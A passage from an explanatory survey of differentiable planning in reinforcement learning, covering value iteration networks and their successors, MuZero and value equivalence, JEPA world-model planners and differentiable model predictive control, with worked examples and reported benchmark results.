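| Update | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
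|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Moving right is worth 0.9 times the value of the right-hand neighbour, whichever cell the robot is in. We can therefore write the move as three weights, (0, 0, 0.9), for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Moving left is (0.9, 0, 0). A set of weights like this is called a kernel. Sliding it along the corridor and adding up the weighted values at each position is called a convolution. Each kernel produces one list of results, called a channel. In the third update, cell 3 gets 0 in the "left" channel and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the "right" channel, and the larger number becomes its new value.

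On a two-dimensional grid, a 3×3 kernel covers a cell and its eight neighbours. The kernel for a move to the north-west has 0.9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The VIN uses one kernel $W^V$ on the values and another, $W^R$, on the rewards:

$$Q_{a,i,j} = \sum_{u,v}\left(W^R_{a,u,v}\,R_{i+u,\,j+v} + W^V_{a,u,v}\,V_{i+u,\,j+v}\right), \qquad V_{i,j} \leftarrow \max_a Q_{a,i,j}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ run over −1, 0 and 1. The network repeats this pair of operations $K$ times with the same weights.

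Gradients can pass through these steps without a relaxation, because a convolution is linear and the maximum passes the gradient only to the action with the highest value. In the corridor, the value of cell 1 after five updates is $0.9^4$ times the goal's reward, so its derivative with respect to that reward is 0.6561. After four updates the derivative is still zero, so if a four-update network chose the wrong move in cell 1, it could not use that mistake to learn that cell 5 should have a higher reward.

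### Four design choices

The designer has to decide how to produce the reward map, how to structure the kernels, how large to make $K$, and which of the resulting values to pass to the policy.

In the grid experiments, Tamar and colleagues gave the network one picture of the obstacles and another of the goal. A small convolutional network with 150 kernels in its first layer turned these into one reward for each cell. For photographs of terrain, they used the same design with more layers.

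The planner used 3×3 kernels and ten channels, although there were only eight possible moves. Training can set the weights to any values, so a channel need not correspond to a move and the weights need not be probabilities. The general design allows the kernels to depend on the observation, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the implementation used the same weights for every cell of every map.

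$K$ must be at least the number of moves to the goal, because with fewer updates the planner chooses its action without any information about where the goal is. Tamar and colleagues used $K$ = 10 on 8×8 grids, 20 on 16×16 grids and 36 on 28×28 grids. Crossing an open 28×28 grid diagonally takes 27 moves, so 36 updates allow for some detours around scattered obstacles, but a maze of that size can require far more.

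Training uses more memory with each extra update. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) avoids this by running the updates until the values converge and applying implicit differentiation to the result.

To reduce $K$, Tamar and colleagues planned first on a map of half the resolution, then fed the coarse values into the full-size planner. On 28×28 grids, this version succeeded in 98.1% of cases with $K$ = 16, compared with 97% for the standard network with $K$ = 36. It did very slightly worse on the smaller grids.

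Planning at several scales also helps with discounting. In a long maze, values far from the goal become so small that neighbouring cells are almost indistinguishable. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.95, which leaves a value of about 0.0005 after 150 cells. The paper uses a different kind of planner, which groups the cells of the largest maze into 12 regions, plans from region to region, and uses the detailed values only near the goal.

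The policy needs very little of the planner's output, because the best move depends only on the values nearby. On grids, Tamar and colleagues gave the policy only the ten $Q$ values at the robot's cell, and one further layer converted them into probabilities for the eight moves. For a particle that moved continuously, they gave it a 5×5 patch of values around the particle.

### Walls as penalties

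Because every cell uses the same kernel, "move right" works everywhere in the planner's model, even when the next cell is a wall. The network can keep the robot out of a wall only by giving the wall cell a low reward.

Suppose cell 3 of the corridor is a wall and each cell's value includes its own reward. With a penalty of −10, the value of cell 3 is −10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −9.19. A robot in cell 2 stays away from the wall because cell 1 has a higher value, 0. With a penalty of −0.5, the value of cell 3 is 0.31 and the value of cell 1 is 0.25, so the robot moves into the wall. The value of cell 1 is itself based on a path through the wall.

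A penalty that works on a small map can fail on a larger one. Suppose the first cell of a detour round the wall is $d$ moves from the goal, so its value is $0.9^d$. If the wall's value is 0.31, the robot takes the detour when $d$ is 11, because the cell's value is 0.314, but walks into the wall when $d$ is 12, because the cell's value is only 0.282. Training on maps with no detours that long does not push the network to learn a larger penalty. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as one of the main difficulties in moving from small grids to larger ones.

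For one sample grid, Tamar and colleagues extracted the reward map that their 2016 network had learned to produce. Obstacles had strongly negative rewards, and every open cell had the same slightly negative reward. The resulting values were highest at the goal and increased along the paths that led to it around the obstacles. Nobody had told the network what an obstacle was, so this is good evidence that it had learned a sensible plan for that grid.

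The 2016 result is weaker evidence about grids in general. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of states it scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a legal move. The robot also got stuck at false peaks in the value map. Their mazes had long routes and many dead ends, which made them harder than the scattered obstacles of 2016. Weak penalties should cause the most trouble in mazes like these.

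### Results from 2016

For each grid size, Tamar and colleagues trained on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths per map, then tested on new maps of the same size. On 28×28 grids, the VIN reached the goal without a collision in 97% of cases. A reactive network with five convolutional layers succeeded in 74.2%, and one whose first layer covered the whole map succeeded in 76.6%. On 8×8 grids, all three succeeded in more than 97% of cases, so the VIN's advantage appeared only on longer routes. The VIN was also much deeper than the other two networks, although it did worse when the researchers gave each of its $K$ updates separate weights.

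The networks differed far more in success rate than in single-move accuracy. On the largest grids, the VIN disagreed with the expert's move 11% of the time and the second reactive network only 9% of the time. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN made its errors in less important places, while the reactive networks learned the easy parts of a route and failed elsewhere. Some of the VIN's disagreements with the expert may not have been errors, since an open grid often has several equally short routes and the expert shows only one.

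Reinforcement learning gave similar results. On 16×16 grids, the VIN succeeded in 82.5% of cases and a reactive network in 33.1%, even though the reactive network trained for twice as many iterations.

In the Mars task, the VIN had to identify from a photograph which of 256 squares contained slopes of 10 degrees or more, and it came within six percentage points of the planner that used a trained obstacle classifier. In the particle task, the VIN ended an average of 0.35 from the target in new layouts, compared with 0.59 for a reactive network. This second comparison slightly favours the VIN, because the researchers initialised its kernels with the correct moves for a grid.

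Tamar and colleagues also tested the VIN on WebNav, a task with no grid, in which a program follows links through a website to find the page that matches a short query. The VIN planned on a simplified graph with less than 3% of the site's pages, where pages similar to the query had a high reward. Starting from the main page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, against 1,025 for a reactive network. From random pages it succeeded on 346 of 4,000, against 304. They explain that planning helped more from random pages because the program may first have to go back up the site, whereas from the main page each link's text already points towards the target.

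The preliminary test on the full Wikipedia gave mixed results. The VIN's first choice was wrong slightly less often than the reactive network's (50.6% against 52.0%), but the right link was missing from its top four choices more often (26.1% against 24.4%). The evidence for planning on the web was therefore weak compared with the strong evidence from grids.

### Letting the planner block a move

Later designers changed the update so that it could represent a wall directly. Nardelli and colleagues gave every cell $(i,j)$ its own propagation number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which the network predicts from the map. In MVProp, the simpler and more successful of their two designs, the update is

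$$v_{ij} \leftarrow \max\left(v_{ij},\ \max_{(i',j')}\left[\,r_{ij} + p_{ij}\,(v_{i'j'} - r_{ij})\,\right]\right)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the cell's reward, also between 0 and 1, and $(i',j')$ runs over the neighbouring cells.

In an open cell of the corridor, $r$ = 0 and $p$ = 0.9, so the cell gets 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour, as before. The goal has $r$ = 1, and the formula keeps its value at 1 without any special rule. A wall has $p$ = 0, so its value stays at 0 and no value passes through it to cells 1 and 2. Walls therefore don't need a penalty, which could be too small for a larger map.

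Their other design, VProp, has propagation numbers too, but it can also represent a wall by a high cost for leaving the cell, so training may still settle on penalties. The researchers trained both designs and a VIN by reinforcement learning, without showing them any expert routes, and measured how often each reached the goal:

| Test maps | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, from the 2016 experiments | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
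| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

The VIN's 63.6% is well below the 82.5% that Tamar and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning on grids of this size. The training set-up may explain part of this gap, but it cannot explain the collapse on larger maps. MVProp also coped with moving obstacles, and after training on 8×8 maps it still worked on 32×32 ones. However, its designers have to know more about the task, because the update assumes that each action leads reliably to one neighbouring cell.

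Ishida and Henriques chose to block individual moves, so a robot may be able to enter a cell from one side but not from another. Their network, CALVIN, predicts the availability $A(s,a)$ of each action in each state, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the future value by it:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,A(s,a)\sum_{s'} P(s'-s\,|\,a)\,V(s')$$

The motion model $P$ is the same in every cell, as in the VIN. When $A$ is close to 0, almost no value flows back from the other side of the wall, and $R(s,a)$ becomes a learned reward for failure. With this change, the share of states in which some illegal move scored as high as a legal one fell from 24.6% to 1.6%.

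On fully visible 15×15 mazes, CALVIN reached the target in 99.0% of trials and the VIN in 75.6%. If the robot could see only two cells ahead and had to explore, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of trials when training gave more weight to moves close to the target. The VIN succeeded in less than 4% with or without this weighting.

The new update does not explain all of this improvement. Ishida and Henriques also trained the motion model directly on the moves in the expert's routes, and without that extra loss CALVIN's success rate fell from 92.2% to 8.3%. On images from a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, CALVIN scored 47.6% and the VIN 45.0%, a difference too small to be conclusive given the variation between runs.

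### Hundreds and thousands of updates

Even if a VIN blocks walls correctly, $K$ must be large enough for value to reach the robot. However, a VIN with a large $K$ does not train. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on 25×25 mazes in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*. With 30 updates, a VIN solved 98.8% of mazes with paths of up to 60 steps and 3.0% of those with paths of 130 to 230 steps. With 150 updates, it solved almost none, even among those with short paths, although the extra updates should do no harm in exact value iteration.

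Highway VIN groups the updates into blocks, each beginning with an ordinary update. During training, the remaining updates in the block follow a randomly chosen action in each cell instead of the best one, so gradients also reach actions that the maximum would ignore. A "filter gate" discards any result lower than the value after the ordinary update, so bad random actions do not harm the plan. An "aggregate gate" then takes a weighted average of the results from every depth in the block, which gives the gradient a shortcut past the intermediate updates. After training, every update uses the best action.

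With 300 updates, Highway VIN solved 90.1% of the mazes with the longest paths. A VIN with ordinary skip connections failed completely at 300 updates, so shortcuts alone were not enough. Highway VIN needed 15 GB of memory for training, compared with 3.1 GB for a plain VIN of the same depth.

The Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), which Wang, Wu and colleagues published in the same year, returns to the fixed kernel. A small convolutional layer looks at the 3×3 patch of map around each cell and produces a separate set of kernels for that cell:

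$$V_{i,j} \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{u,v} T_{i,j,a,u,v}\left(R_{i+u,\,j+v} + V_{i+u,\,j+v}\right)$$

In the corridor, the kernel for "right" in cell 2 can now put nearly all its weight on cell 2 itself, which represents the robot bumping into the wall and staying where it is. With four actions, the layer that produces the kernels has only 324 weights, compared with 36 for a single set of fixed kernels.

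A softmax makes each kernel's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. This matters in a deep network because, if the weights added up to 1.01, repeating the update 5,000 times could multiply a value by about $4 \times 10^{21}$. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and DT-VIN failed on every task. The update also has no discount factor, so a small penalty per move can make the values fall by equal amounts along a route instead of shrinking exponentially.

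Wang, Wu and colleagues also added losses at intermediate layers. If the shortest path is 37 moves long, a correct planner should output the right action after about 37 updates. Training therefore checks the action at layers 40, 50, 60 and so on, up to the last layer, and the error at layer 40 passes back through far fewer layers to reach the reward map. Checking layers that are too shallow for the path makes the planner worse, because it penalizes those layers for not using information that has not yet reached them. In one test, adding losses at every layer regardless of path length gave lower success rates than adding none. The method needs the shortest path length during training, which is easy to get from an expert's route but not from trial and error.

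DT-VIN trained successfully with 5,000 layers. The success rates below are for the best depth that the researchers tried for each network:

| Maze | Shortest path | VIN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35×35 | 200–300 | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100 | 1–600 | 45.1% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

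On the 100×100 mazes, the older networks did best with 600 layers, which is too few to carry value along the longest paths. They scored zero on those paths because deeper versions could not be trained successfully. Gated path planning networks, which replace the maximum with a recurrent unit, also scored zero on paths of more than 600 moves. The 35×35 mazes are a fairer test of the kernels. At 600 layers, DT-VIN with fixed kernels did much worse than the full version, even though both used the extra losses. Training the full version at this depth took 53 GB of memory, compared with 4.2 GB for a VIN.

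Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for mazes of the same size. In the Highway VIN experiments, the robot had to turn before moving in a new direction and each turn counted as a step, whereas in the DT-VIN experiments it could move directly in four directions.

Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, an ordinary planner, could solve all these mazes, and the researchers used it to measure the path lengths in advance. Both papers also include a test without a supplied map in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game *Doom*. A separate network turned first-person views into a map for the planner to use. On 15×15 mazes with paths of 60 to 100 steps, Highway VIN succeeded in 97.0% of cases and a VIN in 69.4%, so Highway VIN kept its advantage when the map was imperfect. But the comparisons included only learned planners, and Dijkstra's algorithm could also have run on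 the predicted map.

*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) describes a planner for long mazes that combines tree search with a diffusion model instead of using value iteration. The diffusion model is a network that generates whole trajectories by gradually removing noise. In simulated mazes for a rolling point and a four-legged "ant" robot, the planner's lead over other diffusion planners grew with maze size. Those robots move continuously, whereas a VIN can plan only after a designer has divided the world into cells.

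## Planning with a latent model learned for the task

For many tasks, such as playing a video game from its screen images, a designer cannot list the states in advance. A latent model learns the states as well. An encoder turns the observation into a vector, and a second network predicts how each action changes that vector. Training can produce any vectors that make the planner's results useful, even if they don't match states of the real world.

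### Gradients through imagined steps

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, started with a model that has no actions and only predicts how much reward will follow. It maps each latent state to the next one, together with a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, and a value network estimates the reward still to come. After $k$ imagined steps the prediction is

$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\left(r^2 + \gamma^2\left(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k + \gamma^k v^k\right)\dots\right)\right)$$

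Training minimizes the squared error between $g^k$ and the total reward from the real environment. The error is backpropagated through all $k$ steps of the unrolled model to train the model, the value network and the encoder.

Because only the total has to be right, an imagined step need not match the length of a real one. In the five-cell corridor of the previous section, cell 1 had a value of 0.6561. A Predictron could compute this value with four steps, each with a discount of 0.9, or with one step that jumps to the goal with a discount of 0.6561.

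In one experiment, the Predictron learned to predict which cells of a 13×13 maze a fixed policy would visit. Its predictions were almost perfect, and successive imagined steps filled in the route from the start onwards, often several moves at a time. The training data contained only finished routes, so the network learned the order without being shown it.

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) added actions to the latent model. TreeQN applies a learned transition for every possible action, then repeats this from each resulting state to a fixed depth. It estimates the values of the final states and passes them back up the tree, adding the predicted reward at each step. Gradients flow from the resulting action values through the whole tree to the encoder. At each branching point, TreeQN replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average so that every branch receives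 a gradient.

With 18 actions, a tree with two levels already has 324 final states, and the tests on Atari video games went no deeper. TreeQN outperformed a comparable network without a tree in eight of nine games. In Seaquest, TreeQN scored 9,302 with one level, while the network without a tree scored 3,465 and a deeper version of that network scored 3,575. Adding a second level to the tree lowered the Seaquest score to 8,241 and made little difference in most other games. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from computing an action's value as a reward plus the value of the next state, and less of it from looking far ahead.

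The trees were also hard to interpret as plans, since Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent often did not take the actions in the highest-scoring branches. They tried training the predicted latent states to match the encodings of the frames that actually followed, but this did not improve performance.

### Learning how to search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores large trees selectively. Each simulation starts from the current state, follows promising actions until it reaches a new state, and evaluates that state. It then updates a visit count and an average value for every action on the path. After the simulations, the planner usually takes the most-visited action.

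*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) turned this procedure into a network. Unlike TreeQN, an MCTSnet gets its transitions from a perfect simulator and learns the search itself. Each state in the tree has a vector of 128 numbers instead of counts and averages. An embedding network computes the vector for a new state, a backup network updates each parent's vector from its child's, and a readout network turns the root's vector into an action.

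Ordinary gradients pass through these three networks, but not through the choice of which action to explore, because that choice is a discrete sample. To train that choice, the researchers used REINFORCE, which makes sampled choices more likely if they led to good results. They judged each simulation mainly by how much it reduced the loss soon afterwards, which gave a less noisy signal than the final loss alone.

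The MCTSnet was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of levels. MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed about 20 times as many to match the MCTSnet. A stronger version of MCTS that also had a learned policy solved about 65%. The MCTSnet had learned by imitating a search with about 2,000 simulations per move, so part of its advantage came from training that compressed a long search into a much shorter one.

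### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a latent model with ordinary MCTS. Their system, MuZero, has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ encodes the observations so far as a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs an estimate of its value and a policy prior, which assigns a probability to each action.

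To choose a move, MuZero runs MCTS inside this model, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. At each state in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far, $N$ the visit count, $P$ the policy prior and $c$ about 1.25. The second term favours actions that the prior rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

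Training does not differentiate this search. It takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position with $h$, and applies $g$ five times using the five actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares the model's predictions with three targets:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right] + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward. In board games, $z$ is the final result, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's value estimate at the end of them. The target $\pi$ is the share of search visits that went to each action. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Gradients run back through the five applications of $g$ into $h$, but the search's outputs enter the loss as fixed numbers. The search can therefore be any length and make discrete choices, without relaxing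 those choices or storing its steps for backpropagation.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero searched with the true rules. MuZero received the legal moves only for the current position and had to learn the rest. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the best earlier system, which did not use a model.

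### Value equivalence

Nothing in MuZero's loss requires a latent state to describe the board or the screen. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined when such a model is good enough. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, one planning update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

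with the action $a$ drawn from the policy and the next state $s'$ from the model. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment is good enough for planning with that set, even if all its other predictions are wrong.

Suppose the corridor has a goal at both ends, each with a value of 1, and the discount is 0.9. The best achievable values of the five cells are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A false model is correct everywhere except in cell 3, where it swaps the two moves, so that "left" leads to cell 4 and "right" to cell 2. The true and false models both give each move from cell 3 a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They therefore assign the same value to every cell, even though they predict different positions after a move from cell 3. A robot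 that starts in cell 3, uses the false model and plans again after each move still reaches a goal in two moves.

The values no longer agree under a different policy. If the robot always moves left from cell 3, it actually reaches the left-hand goal in two moves, so the policy is worth 0.81. In the false model, the robot moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, so the policy is worth 0.

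Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the set can only reduce the number of equivalent models. If the rewards in this corridor are known, two policies ("always left" and "always right") and five independent functions are enough to rule out every transition table except the true one. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers models that give the right long-run values for each policy in a set. It shows that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard, so driving the loss to zero would give an equivalent model.

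### What MuZero's model contains

In practice, training does not reduce the loss to zero, and it covers only actions that the agent took. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They ran the same sequences of actions in each agent's learned model and in the real environment, and compared the total rewards.

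The error for the agent's own behaviour was close to zero over one or two steps but grew with every further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The researchers also ranked every possible sequence of eight actions (four in the spacecraft task and Breakout) by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very poor value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to pick a good policy if the model underestimates its value.

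He and colleagues then tested planning with the model alone, replacing the value network with random play inside the model and the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. Planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than planning with the true game. When they restored the policy prior, planning did better than the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. Besides saving time, the prior evidently keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

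This was a harsher test than normal use. With the value network, planning clearly beat the policy prior throughout training in all three tasks, but some of that gain may come from the value network rather than the model.

### What the search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero: producing training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. The experiments covered eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

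| Variant | Targets from full search | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The trained agent kept most of the benefit when it stopped searching and acted reactively, following only its policy network. In the final test, search made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Deep search was rarely needed during training either, and looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

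More search could also hurt performance. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below full MuZero's. Replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, severely hurt performance even with a perfect simulator. The value network was apparently unreliable for states the agent's policy seldom reaches, so the problem He and colleagues found in the model affects the value estimates too.

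In most of these tasks, search was useful mainly for training the policy. The main exception is Go, where planning at the moment of decision also helps because exact lookahead matters and the learned model is accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training, and its play kept improving as much as that of a search using the true rules. In Atari games, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations.

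Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents on new mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but beyond that it made the results sharply worse. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

### Planning with learned features

A model can also learn from observations, in addition to rewards and values. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, which extends MuZero with a loss that penalizes the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the agent's next observation. A very similar loss had not worked for TreeQN, but He and colleagues suggest that such losses may help a model generalize when data are scarce.

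Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) rely on this kind of prediction and can work without rewards. The network encodes an image as a vector of features and learns to predict the features of later images, without generating pixels. It could succeed trivially by giving every image the same features. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), designers usually prevent this by adding a loss that keeps the features varied, or by computing the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

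*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the idea to a robot arm. The researchers first trained a video encoder, on over a million hours of internet video according to a later paper, and froze it. They then trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of the encoder, using recordings of people operating the arm remotely. One loss trains the predictor to predict the next features from the true current ones. A second loss trains it with its own predictions fed back in, so that it learns to keep errors from building up over several steps.

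To use such a model, the operator supplies a picture of the desired result. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains a similar predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations, describes the planning loop. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts the features each would lead to, and scores each by how close those features are to the goal picture's. It then samples again around the best sequences, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. Finally, it carries out the first action of the best plan and starts over, which makes the loop a form of model predictive control with a learned model.

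The planner needs no gradients, and its mistakes do not train the model. These systems have therefore returned to what Karpathy called the standard approach of learning a model first and then planning with it. In exchange, the operator can set a new goal without retraining, whereas MuZero's model predicts rewards for only one task. Planning is still slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, although planning with generated video takes about four minutes.

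The distance between features can also be a poor measure of progress towards a goal. A robot on the wrong side of a wall may see almost the same image as it would at the goal but still be many moves away. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* calls earlier results with these planners "promising yet still limited", and trains the features so that the distance between those of two states reflects the value of getting from one state to the other. The model thus learns value again, but for reaching any goal instead of for a single reward.

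### Are such systems more controllable?

Machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun proposed the JEPA programme in 2022. According to *VJEPA* (2026), he wants agents to learn predictive models at several levels and timescales and to plan with them, without reconstructing observations or explicitly modelling rewards. He has also argued that such systems would be easier to control than networks that produce their outputs directly. The planning systems choose actions by optimizing an objective at run time, so people can inspect that objective, change it, and add constraints that every plan must satisfy.

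The robot experiments support part of this argument. Changing the goal picture changes the behaviour, a form of control that a policy trained for one task lacks. Constraints are harder, because the planner can enforce them only on quantities that the features record. If the features leave out the tilt of a cup, the planner cannot keep the cup upright. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting features does not by itself encourage a network to keep the information needed for control.

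They added one loss for recovering the action from two successive feature vectors, and another that ties the features to the robot's measured position and motion. The resulting planner succeeded in 100% of trials in a two-room navigation task, 98% in a pushing task and 87% in a cube-handling task. Adding the second loss improved success in all four tasks. This is good evidence that designers can make the features more useful for control, but doing so required physical measurements. The success rates also do not show whether a planner would respect a safety constraint on the way to its goal.

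The MuZero results are another reason for doubt, because a planner that searches freely can choose actions for which its model is wrong. A constraint that holds in the model may then be violated in the world. MuZero's policy prior reduces this risk by keeping the search close to past behaviour, but it makes the system depend on a learned policy as well as the stated objective.

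## Building a controller with differentiable model predictive control

In differentiable model predictive control (MPC), the controller solves an optimization problem at every time step, and training can use errors in its actions to correct the cost or the dynamics in that problem. This method is used mostly for machines that move continuously, such as cars and drones. The robot-arm planners in the previous section instead choose actions by sampling, and their mistakes are not used to train the model.

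### The control problem

At each time step, the controller measures the current state $x_{\text{init}}$ and solves

$$\min_{x_{1:T},\,u_{1:T}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t(x_t,u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 = x_{\text{init}},\ \ x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t),\ \ x_t \in \mathcal{X},\ \ u_t \in \mathcal{U}$$

For a car, the state $x_t$ might contain the position, heading, speed and steering angle, and the control $u_t$ might contain the acceleration and steering speed. The dynamics $f$ predict the next state. The cost $C_t$ penalizes whatever the designer wants to avoid, such as hard braking or distance from the middle of the lane. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. The sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ define the constraints, such as staying on the road and within the engine's power. Because the controller carries out only the first control before planning again, it can correct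 for errors in the model.

Engineers can usually get good dynamics and control limits from physics, but the cost function is harder to write. In a drone race, the aim is to pass every gate quickly without crashing, and a crash is a sudden event that provides no useful gradient. Engineers therefore often compute a reference trajectory in advance and penalize distance from it. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, point out that this approach can fail when the drone flies near its physical limits. With differentiable MPC, the controller can learn the cost function during training instead.

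### A controller with one step

Take a robot at position $x = 0$ that should reach $g = 1$ and plans a single move $u$. Its next state is $x + u$, and its cost is

$$\tfrac12\,q\,(x+u-g)^2 + \tfrac12\,r\,u^2$$

The weight $q = 3$ penalizes missing the goal, and $r = 1$ penalizes effort. At the minimum, the slope with respect to $u$ is zero, so

$$u^\star = \frac{q\,(g-x)}{q+r} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial q} = \frac{r\,(g-x)}{(q+r)^2} = 0.0625$$

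The robot stops short of the goal because the objective penalizes effort. Suppose an expert in the same position moves by 0.8. Because the derivative is positive, raising $q$ brings the controller's move closer to the expert's, and the two are equal at $q = 4$.

Training can correct the dynamics in the same way. If the next state is $x + bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor, the derivative of the action with respect to $b$ is −0.375 at $b = 1$, so a stronger motor needs less control.

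If we cap $u$ at 0.5, the action is 0.5 and stays there when $q$ changes slightly, so its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero, as it is for any solution held at a limit.

### Many steps with linear dynamics

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a control problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no limits. Write $\tau_t$ for the state and control at step $t$ stacked into one vector. The problem is

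$$\min_{\tau_{1:T}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\tfrac12\,\tau_t^\top C_t\,\tau_t + c_t^\top \tau_t\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 = x_{\text{init}},\ \ x_{t+1} = F_t\,\tau_t + f_t$$

The standard solver works backwards from the last step. Suppose the lowest possible cost from step $t+1$ onwards is $\tfrac12 x^\top V_{t+1}x + v_{t+1}^\top x$ plus a constant. Adding the cost of step $t$ gives a quadratic function of $\tau_t$ with coefficients

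$$M_t = C_t + F_t^\top V_{t+1} F_t, \qquad m_t = c_t + F_t^\top\left(V_{t+1} f_t + v_{t+1}\right)$$

Setting its slope with respect to $u_t$ to zero gives a linear rule for the control:

$$u_t = K_t\,x_t + k_t, \qquad K_t = -M_{t,uu}^{-1}M_{t,ux}, \qquad k_t = -M_{t,uu}^{-1}m_{t,u}$$

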